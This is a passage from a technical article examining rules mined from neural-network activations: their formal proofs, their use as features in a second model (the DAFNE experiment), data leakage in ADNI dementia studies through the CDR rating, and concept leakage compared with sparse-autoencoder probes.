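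This result is less impressive than it sounds because the rule concerns the layer of ten units that appear to be the network's scores for the ten digits. The rule requires unit 5 to be above 2,202.6 and puts upper limits on all the others. Eight of these limits are below 1,800, so those digits can't have the highest score. The solver only had to rule out the digit 9, which has a limit of 2,664. Gopinath and colleagues had warned that rules too close to the output are uninteresting.

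A rule for the digit 2 about the layer of 32 units was much harder for the solver. After 20 minutes, it had proved that six of the nine other digits were impossible and had run out of time on the remaining three.

The proofs also cover fewer inputs than the rules do. The tool first searches for counterexamples only among inputs whose pixels and activations lie between the lowest and highest values seen in the supporting training images. A new image can satisfy the rule but fall outside these limits, where the proof doesn't apply, so anyone relying on the proof has to check both. A proven rule can also repeat the network's mistakes, such as classifying a 3 as a 5.

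*Prophecy* also reports rules for CLIP, a much larger model that relates images to text. They were meant to predict, from 263,168 activations, whether CLIP would classify a picture of a car or truck correctly. These rules come without proofs, and they did badly on new images. We can work out from the published percentages that the test set has 100 correctly classified images and 49 misclassified ones, and that the rule for "correct" is true of 103 images, 69 of which were classified correctly. That is 67%, the same as the share of correctly classified images in the whole test set, so the rule has no predictive value there. *Prophecy* describes the rules as showing potential, but with so many activations and only 348 training images, a perfect fit to the training data is easy to find by luck.

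The redescriptions of Mihelčić and colleagues can't be proved as they stand, because they have exceptions in the data. For unit 9 in the dementia network, the 26 patients who satisfy only one of the two rules are already counterexamples. An activation rule about the last hidden layer might still imply a class, and testing this takes only arithmetic. The lead of class k over class j is a weighted sum of the activations, so its smallest possible value is

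smallest lead = constant + Σ min (wᵢₖ − wᵢⱼ) aᵢ

where each minimum is over the range allowed for unit i. If the result is positive for every other class j, the rule is proven. The automobile rule for the first image network restricts only three of 512 units, and the other 509 would each contribute their worst case, so this test would probably fail.

### Proven rules as fast classifiers

Activation rules about an early layer can save computation. Gopinath and colleagues propose running the network up to that layer and checking whether the activations satisfy any of the rules. If they satisfy one, its class is the answer and the remaining layers don't need to run. Otherwise, the network continues as usual. If the rules are proven, the outputs are exactly the same as the full network's.

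Their experiment used unproven rules mined from a layer of 4,608 units in a more accurate digit network. Each rule they kept was right for at least 98% of the validation images it covered. Using the rules reduced the running time by 22%, but accuracy fell from 0.9943 to 0.9903, which is about 70% more errors. The method suits cases in which speed matters more than a few extra mistakes. Someone who can't accept any extra mistakes would need proven rules, and these papers report proofs only for much smaller layers.

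### How often do unproven local rules fail?

Anchors, a popular method for explaining single predictions, looks for a short rule such that similar inputs satisfying it nearly always get the same prediction. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) used a solver to check whether such rules hold for every possible input.

In one of their examples, a simple model that classifies animals labels a pit viper "reptile", and Anchors explains this with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins". A toad satisfies the same rule, but the model labels it "amphibian". To repair the rule, the researchers started with all the viper's features and went through them one at a time, removing each only if the solver confirmed that the rest still guaranteed "reptile". This left the rule "no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs,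 a tail".

They repeated the check for every distinct input in five datasets. The models were boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, so the percentages may not carry over to neural networks.

| Data | Anchors with a counterexample | Average number of conditions in an anchor | Average number in a proven rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Loans | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
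| Recidivism | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

A rule fails if it has a single counterexample anywhere, even one describing a person who could not exist, so these failure rates don't mean that the rules are usually wrong. The German credit data have 21 features, so a rule with two conditions leaves 19 free. If each of these were a yes-or-no feature, there would be 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations, and a rule that held for all but one of them would still fail. Such a rule would be an excellent local classifier but a poor basis for promising that the model will never refuse a certain kind of applicant.

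The same kind of check works on neural networks small enough for the solver to handle. Gopinath and colleagues used it on ACAS Xu and found a case where the speeds of both aircraft were irrelevant to a "clear of conflict" rule once the distance and the two angles were fixed. *Prophecy* lists this among the tool's uses. Mihelčić and colleagues report no such check for their input rules.

### Why a proven rule can miss the mechanism

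The animal model is small enough to compare a proven rule with the actual computation. It gives each class a score that depends on the answer to one question, then picks the class with the highest score. The score for "reptile" is 0.0290 if the animal is venomous and −0.0445 if not. The repaired rule doesn't mention venom. It works because its six conditions push the scores of all the other classes down to −0.0537 or lower, so "reptile" scores highest in either case. Someone reading the rule might think the model recognises reptiles by their tails and missing legs.

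A second proven rule for the same viper replaces "a tail" with "venomous". The score for "reptile" is then 0.0290. The score for "amphibian", which depends on the tail, can't exceed 0.0079, so "reptile" still has the highest score. A solver would accept both rules, and removing any condition from either one would break its guarantee.

Proven activation rules have the same problem. In the earlier network where units u and v both copy the input but only v affects the output, a solver would prove the rule "if u is 1, the output is 1". Gopinath and colleagues suggest that their rules about a layer can be used to identify influential neurons, but this rule would identify u, which has no influence on the output. Looking for the shortest rule doesn't help, because "if v is 1, the output is 1" is equally short.

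The proof succeeds because it considers only combinations of activations that some input produces, and no input makes u and v differ. A stricter test would let units outside the rule take any value, even if no input produces the resulting combination. The rule about u would then fail, because the output is 0 when u is 1 and v is 0, but the rule about v would pass. The arithmetic test for the last hidden layer is strict in this way, since it lets every unrestricted unit take its worst value. Passing it would show that holding the restricted units in their ranges is enough to produce the output, which an intervention tests one input at a time. It would not show which property of the input puts the units in those ranges.

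## Do mined descriptions help as features for another model?

A mined feature is useful if it helps a second model predict better, even if it doesn't show how a network works. The closest published experiment had mixed results, but it used rules mined from ordinary data tables instead of hidden units.

### The DAFNE experiment

The experiment comes from Mihelčić and Šmuc's *Rules, subgroups and redescriptions as features in classification tasks*, a workshop paper from 2022 that appeared in print in 2023. It introduces DAFNE, a program that mines rules from a table, adds each rule as a column and tests whether the new columns help a classifier. DAFNE uses four kinds of rules:

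- Supervised rules predict a class. Two standard rule learners find them with the help of the class labels.
- Subgroups come from CN2-SD, which also uses the labels.
- Redescriptions here are pairs of rules over different columns of the same table. CLUS-RM, the algorithm that ExItNeRdoM builds on, finds them without labels.
- Descriptive rules are the single rules that CLUS-RM tries to pair up. They don't depend on the labels either.

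One run of DAFNE works like this:

1. Split the table into 80% training rows and 20% test rows.
2. Mine supervised rules and subgroups from the training rows. Mine redescriptions and descriptive rules from all rows, including the test rows without their labels.
3. Add a column for each rule.
4. Keep only the columns that pass Boruta, a test that asks whether a column helps a large set of decision trees more than shuffled columns do. Then remove redundant columns.
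5. Train eight kinds of classifier on several versions of the data, with and without the mined columns.
6. Measure each classifier's AUPRC on the test rows.

Mihelčić and Šmuc did this 40 times on each of five public datasets. They used the arrhythmia data twice, once to predict the type of arrhythmia and once to predict only whether a patient has one. The table shows the median AUPRC for some of the 48 combinations of task and classifier.

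| Task | Classifier | All original columns | Selected original columns | Selected original columns and redescriptions | All selected columns, original and mined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia (yes or no) | Multilayer perceptron | 0.798 | 0.508 | 0.508 | 0.825 |
| Arrhythmia (type) | Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.647 |
| Breast cancer | Multilayer perceptron | 0.984 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.911 |
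| Breast cancer | Decision stump | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.839 |
| Wine | Random forest | 1.000 | 0.850 | 0.895 | 0.991 |
| Sports articles | Decision tree (J48) | 0.664 | 0.739 | 0.739 | 0.793 |

A multilayer perceptron is an ordinary neural network, and a decision stump is a decision tree with a single split.

### How much did the mined columns help?

Whether mined descriptions help depends on the baseline. Adding the selected mined columns to the selected original columns raised the median in 34 of the 48 combinations and lowered it in 12. However, the combined columns gave a higher median than all the original columns in only 17 combinations and a lower one in 29.

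The mined columns therefore contain useful information, but much of it seems to replace information that the selection step removed. For the perceptron on the yes-or-no arrhythmia task, selection alone cut the score from 0.798 to 0.508, and adding the mined columns then raised it to 0.825. DAFNE never trains a classifier on all the original columns plus the mined ones, so we can't tell whether the mined columns would help if no original columns were removed.

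The arrhythmia gain also provides little evidence about redescriptions, because no redescription or descriptive rule survived the selection in any of the 40 runs. The improvement came from subgroups and supervised rules, which the algorithms found using the labels. Subgroups alone brought the score to 0.822.

Across all six tasks, the final set of columns included at least one redescription in 34 of 240 runs, 20 of them on the wine data. Adding redescriptions to the selected original columns raised the median in eight combinations, six of them on wine, and lowered it in one. Nearly all the other medians stayed the same. One printed median, 0.96, must be a misprint because it is higher than the maximum next to it. In all eight combinations where the median rose, the classifier still scored lower than it did with all the original columns.

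Mihelčić and Šmuc are more positive, partly because they also count the best of the 40 runs. In their example, a decision stump on the breast-cancer data scored 0.881 with redescriptions and 0.816 with the original columns. But a redescription reached the final set in only one run on these data, and the median with redescriptions was still 0.816. The best run without mined columns scored 0.864. Nobody could have known in advance which run to use, and choosing the one with the best score on the test rows introduces selection bias.

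They also ran Boruta on the test rows alone to see whether the same columns still counted as important. On Abalone, a shellfish dataset, 34% of the redescriptions counted as important on the training rows and 3% on the test rows. The test set is only a quarter as large, which makes weak relationships harder to detect, and the share of important subgroups also fell, from 85% to 49%, so the drop doesn't prove that the other redescriptions' importance was due to chance. On the wine data, the share of important redescriptions was 27% both times.

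DAFNE's scores are also harder to interpret because it mines the test rows, though without their labels. Mihelčić and Šmuc consider this an advantage, since a company or hospital often has the new rows before it has to make predictions about them. But *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy*, a systematic review, treats features as leaked when they come from a model fitted to the whole dataset. Leakage means that a model benefits from information it would not have in real use. A hospital that receives its patients one at a time can't mine next month's patients, so DAFNE's scores may overstate how well it would work there. The effect could be small because the test labels stay hidden, but the experiment has no version without the test rows for comparison.

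### What changes when the rules come from a network?

DAFNE's rules summarise columns that the classifier could already use. An activation rule summarises the output of another model. If the second model receives all the inputs x of the first network, the activation a is a function of those inputs, and

I(Y; x, a) = I(Y; x)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and Y is the outcome to predict. The activation adds no information about the outcome. It can still help by providing the result of a calculation that is hard for the second model to learn, especially if the first network had far more training data. But if the first network receives brain scans and the second model receives only test scores, the activation can also add new information.

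The second model also inherits the first network's mistakes. For their control experiment, Mihelčić and colleagues trained 20 dementia networks, which correctly diagnosed 66% to 71% of the test patients. A column from such a network may be wrong about many of the patients the network misdiagnosed. The second model also inherits shortcuts. If the X-ray unit that responds to hospital markings becomes a column called "lung opacity" in a model that predicts who needs intensive care, that model will rely on the markings, and readers won't be able to tell from its list of columns.

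Retraining the first network changes what an activation rule means, but the rule still returns yes or no for every patient. The second model would keep running without an error message, so anyone who updates the network has to mine new rules and retrain the second model.

Diagnostic categories can change too. The dementia data come from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running study in the United States and Canada. According to ADNI's *Diagnostic Cohorts*, the study stopped dividing mild cognitive impairment into early and late after its second phase, and also dropped its separate group for memory concerns. The published network has separate outputs for early impairment, late impairment and memory concerns, so some of its units may help draw distinctions that later data no longer contain.

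### How training labels get into the second model

The most serious risk comes from training both models on the same patients. A network partly memorises the patients it was trained on, so its activations can indicate their diagnoses more clearly than they would for new patients.

Suppose a rule about one unit matches the diagnosis for 99% of the patients who trained the network but only 75% of new patients. A memory test matches it for 85% of both. Suppose also that impaired and healthy patients are equally common and that the errors of the unit and the test are independent. If an analyst trains the second model on the network's training patients, it will estimate that when the unit and the test disagree, the odds that the unit is right are

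(0.99 / 0.01) × (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 17.5

For new patients, the odds are

(0.75 / 0.25) × (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 0.53

The memory test is then nearly twice as likely to be right as the unit. But the second model has learned to rely on the unit, so adding the column lowers its accuracy on new patients from 85% to 75%. If the analyst also tests the model on patients whose data trained the network, its accuracy will appear to be 99%.

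### A three-way split

A split into three parts prevents this. With 1,200 patients, it could look like this:

| Part | Patients | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | Train the first network, then keep it fixed |
| B | 400 | Run the network, mine the rules and train the second model, once with and once without the mined columns |
| C | 200 | Compare the two versions of the second model, once, at the very end |

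The network is not trained on the diagnoses in part B, so the second model learns how reliable the unit is for new patients. In the example, the match would be about 75%, and the second model would give the memory test more weight. Part C is what *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models* calls a lock box, a set of data that nobody uses until the final evaluation.

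The algorithm in part B can mine rules from the same 400 patients used to train the second model, as long as it doesn't see the outcome. If the analyst picks the rules that best match the outcome, those rules will look better in part B than they are. The analyst then has to choose the rules again in each round of cross-validation, without using that round's held-out patients, or choose them using a separate group of patients.

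All records of one patient must go into the same part of the data split. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes an experiment in which Yagis and colleagues split the same set of brain scans in two ways. Accuracy was 94% when slices of one person's scan could appear in both the training and test sets, but 66% when all of a person's slices stayed together.

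Even with a clean split, 200 patients may be too few to show a modest improvement. Suppose the two versions of the second model give different predictions for 20 patients in part C, and the version with the mined columns is right for 14 of them, which makes its accuracy 4 percentage points higher. If neither version were better, a result at least this uneven would still occur about 12% of the time.

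Splitting also leaves the first network with only half of the patients to train on. A common way to avoid this when combining models is to train several copies of the first model, each without one group of patients, and use each copy's predictions only for the group it hasn't seen. This works for predictions because "Alzheimer's disease" means the same in every copy, but it doesn't work for activation rules because unit 21 in one copy doesn't correspond to unit 21 in another. Input rules don't have this problem, since a rule about a memory score also means the same in every copy.

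The published dementia experiment has only part A, the patients used to train the network, and part B, the 275 patients used for mining. The training patients can't also serve as part C because the network has already learned from their diagnoses, so a test of mined features would need new patients.

### Does the dementia rating give away the diagnosis?

Splitting the data carefully doesn't help if a column contains part of the answer. For example, the rule that the dementia rating lies between 4 and 10 mainly picks out patients with Alzheimer's disease. Before using this rule to predict the diagnosis, we need to know whether doctors used the rating to make the diagnosis.

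The rating is the "sum of boxes" of the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), labeled CDRSB in the data. After assessing the patient and a caregiver, a rater scores six areas of daily functioning, such as memory, in separate boxes. The sum of boxes is the total of these six scores. A fixed scheme also turns them into an overall rating, where 0 means no dementia and 3 means severe dementia.

ADNI uses the overall rating to decide who may join each group. The protocol of its second phase, ADNI (2010), sets these conditions for new participants:

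| Group | Overall rating | Memory box | What else defines the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | 0 | 0 | No memory complaint beyond what is normal for the person's age |
| Significant memory concern | 0 | 0 | A memory concern, confirmed by a questionnaire |
| Early mild cognitive impairment | 0.5 | At least 0.5 | Moderately low score on a story-recall test |
| Late mild cognitive impairment | 0.5 | At least 0.5 | Lower score on the same test |
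| Mild Alzheimer's disease | 0.5 or 1.0 | No separate condition | Lower score on a general cognitive test, and standard criteria for probable Alzheimer's disease |

The rating therefore enters the diagnosis directly. Patients with mild cognitive impairment have a memory box of at least 0.5, and patients with Alzheimer's disease have an overall rating above 0, so neither group can have a sum of 0 when they join. A rule requiring a sum of 0 at entry can therefore pick out only people from the two healthiest groups. One published redescription contains this condition, along with a range for memory problems in everyday life. The 122 training patients it picks out are all cognitively normal or have a memory concern, as the protocol guarantees.

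The rule for a sum between 4 and 10 is less circular. The protocol sets no limit on the sum, and patients with either late impairment or Alzheimer's disease can have an overall rating of 0.5. But only Alzheimer's patients can enroll with a rating of 1.0, and patients with high sums tend to have high overall ratings. Much of the rule's precision for Alzheimer's disease probably comes from this enrollment criterion.

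The rating can't settle every diagnosis, because both healthy groups require a rating of 0 and both groups with mild impairment require 0.5. Other tests have to distinguish between groups with the same rating. A model that receives the rating therefore has little left to learn for the easier distinctions but still has to learn the harder ones.

*Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* discusses the same problem in research on physical frailty and calls it circularity. Researchers often define a functional deficit by measures such as walking speed and grip strength, then use the same measures to predict it. Such a model can score almost perfectly without having learned anything about the body.

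### What happens without the rating?

Ghiasi, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable machine learning for predicting longitudinal dementia status*, studied this problem in OASIS-2, another dementia dataset whose diagnostic groups depend on the CDR. Earlier studies that gave their models the CDR reported accuracies of up to 99.08%. Ghiasi and colleagues removed it and kept all of a patient's visits in the same set, and their best model reached 69.7% accuracy.

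Removing the rating doesn't explain the whole difference, because Ghiasi and colleagues also changed the split, and the study with 99.08% predicted two classes instead of three. Some models with the rating scored much lower, so a modest score doesn't rule out leakage. One study labelled everyone with a rating above 0 as having Alzheimer's disease and included the rating among the inputs, but reported only 82.5%, even though checking whether the rating was above 0 would have given the right label every time.

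Warren and Moustafa (2026), in *Functional and Clinical*, chose cleaner inputs from ADNI data. They left out the tests that ADNI's doctors use for the diagnosis, including the CDR, and kept five others. A neural network given these five tests and brain scans distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with 90% accuracy, compared with 58% for scans alone. The study had only 52 participants, so these figures are rough, but they suggest the remaining tests contain a lot of information.

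By this standard, the published redescription that has J = 0.75 and covers 12 patients would make a better feature than the rule about the rating. Its input rule uses four tests that Warren and Moustafa kept, plus a brain-scan measure. One of the four is a cognitive test called ADAS. ADNI's protocol requires the person who gives the dementia rating not to know the ADAS results, which makes a hidden link between the rating and the test less likely. However, the rule covers so few patients that, as a feature, it can improve only a few predictions.

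Deleting the rating from the second model's table may not remove all of its information if the table also contains activation rules. Mihelčić and colleagues report that the rating correlates strongly with unit 21, but they don't list the network's inputs, so we don't know whether the rating is among them. If it is, a column for unit 21 would still contain some of the rating's information. Otherwise, the unit's activation for a new patient depends only on permitted inputs, and the correlation arises from those inputs. We can't use the network's accuracy to determine which is true, because even a model with the rating would have difficulty separating early from late impairment.

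Whether the rating is a fair input also depends on what the second model predicts. If doctors partly based a diagnosis on the rating, using the rating to predict that diagnosis is circular. Today's rating is a fair input for predicting who will need care at home within a year, as long as nobody uses it to decide who gets that care. The clinic knows the rating before the outcome occurs, so the model can be useful even if the rating is its strongest input.

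### Concept bottlenecks and hidden information

Concept bottleneck models, which are better studied, also feed named features from one model into another. A network first predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as "the X-ray shows opacity", and a second model then predicts the class from these concepts alone. People can read the predicted concepts and correct any that are wrong.

A concept's value can contain information beyond the concept itself, which researchers call concept leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) showed this and concluded that it makes explanations of the final prediction misleading. Concept leakage differs from the leakage of test data or diagnoses because the extra information is inside a feature whose name doesn't reveal it.

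Suppose a network gives the concept "opacity" a value of 0.95 when an image shows both opacity and a hospital marking, and 0.85 when it shows opacity without the marking. Both values mean "opacity is present", but a second model can use the marking by splitting the images at 0.90, while its decision is explained only in terms of opacity. Rounding both values to 1 would remove the information about the marking.

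Mined features are already yes-or-no columns, so each can carry at most one bit, but several together can restore what rounding removed. For example, if one rule covers activations between 0.8 and 0.9 and another covers those between 0.9 and 1.0, the two columns again reveal the marking. ExItNeRdoM mines rules for many ranges of the same unit. A unit with seven bins can provide up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 bits per patient, and 24 such units can provide up to about 67 bits, which could be enough to identify almost every patient in the data.

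Mined features might leak less than the concepts in a concept bottleneck, because the network they come from is already trained and can't adapt to the second model. Developers often train the two halves of a bottleneck together, which favors concepts that carry extra information useful to the second half. But the mined network's units still encode whatever helped with its original task, and that information need not match the names that mining gave them.

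### Sparse-autoencoder features and plain probes

Work on sparse autoencoders gives better evidence on whether readable features improve predictions. Like mined rules, sparse autoencoder features are derived from a network's activations, so the natural baseline is a plain probe, which predicts from a weighted sum of those activations.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared autoencoder features with ordinary methods in four difficult situations where readable features might have an advantage: few training examples, unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data from a different distribution. The autoencoder features did better on some individual datasets. But adding them to a set of ordinary methods and choosing among all of these did not consistently improve on the ordinary methods alone. The features also looked promising for finding spurious correlations and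 faulty data, but simpler methods achieved similar results.

Later that year, a team at Google DeepMind reported that probes on autoencoder features were worse than plain probes at recognising harmful requests in new kinds of data. To reconcile such failures with more positive findings, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue that these features are useful for discovering concepts nobody has thought of, but less useful for detecting concepts people can already name and label.

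A model with mined columns should beat one that receives the raw activations, as well as one that uses only the original columns, because an activation rule can't contain information that the activations lack. In a fair test, the mined-column and raw-activation models would use parts B and C of the same split.

Mined rules could improve on a linear probe because they can pick out a middle range of an activation, whereas the probe's score can only rise or fall steadily as the activation increases. For example, the redescription with J = 0.75 requires unit 23 to be between 0.98 and 1.41. A single weight on unit 23 can't favour these patients over both patients with lower activations and patients with higher ones. Adding a yes-or-no column for the range would let the probe do this. A decision tree on the raw activations could find the same range with two splits, so the comparison should include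 one too.

### Can we trust an explanation with readable names?

Columns such as "dementia rating between 4 and 10" make a decision tree easy to read, which is a large part of its appeal, but they don't guarantee a reliable explanation. In the study by Ghiasi and colleagues, all the inputs have familiar names, yet the two best models relied on different ones. One relied mainly on a general cognitive test and changes in a measure of head size, and the other on education, age and skull volume. Each explanation may be right about its own model, but neither is enough to establish what indicates dementia.

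The choice of columns can also depend on chance. On the Abalone data, a redescription reached DAFNE's final set in nine of 40 runs, even though every run used the same rows and labels. Someone who runs the program only once might conclude that a pair of rules is important when another run might not include it.

Another problem arises when a feature gets its name from the input rule but its values from the activation rule. Suppose the clinic's care model has a column called "memory score at most 20", but the clinic fills it in by checking whether the unit's activation is between 1.0 and 2.5. In the toy table, patient 5 gets a "yes" with a memory score of 24, and patient 6 gets a "no" with a score of 18. If the model predicts that patient 5 will need care and the prediction is explained by "the memory score is at most 20", the explanation is false, even though it correctly identifies the column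 the model used.

The clinic can check how much this matters by putting the real memory scores in the column and rerunning the care model on the patients in part C. If the predictions get worse, the model was using something in the activation that the name doesn't mention. If they stay as good, the clinic can use the memory score instead of the first network for this column.
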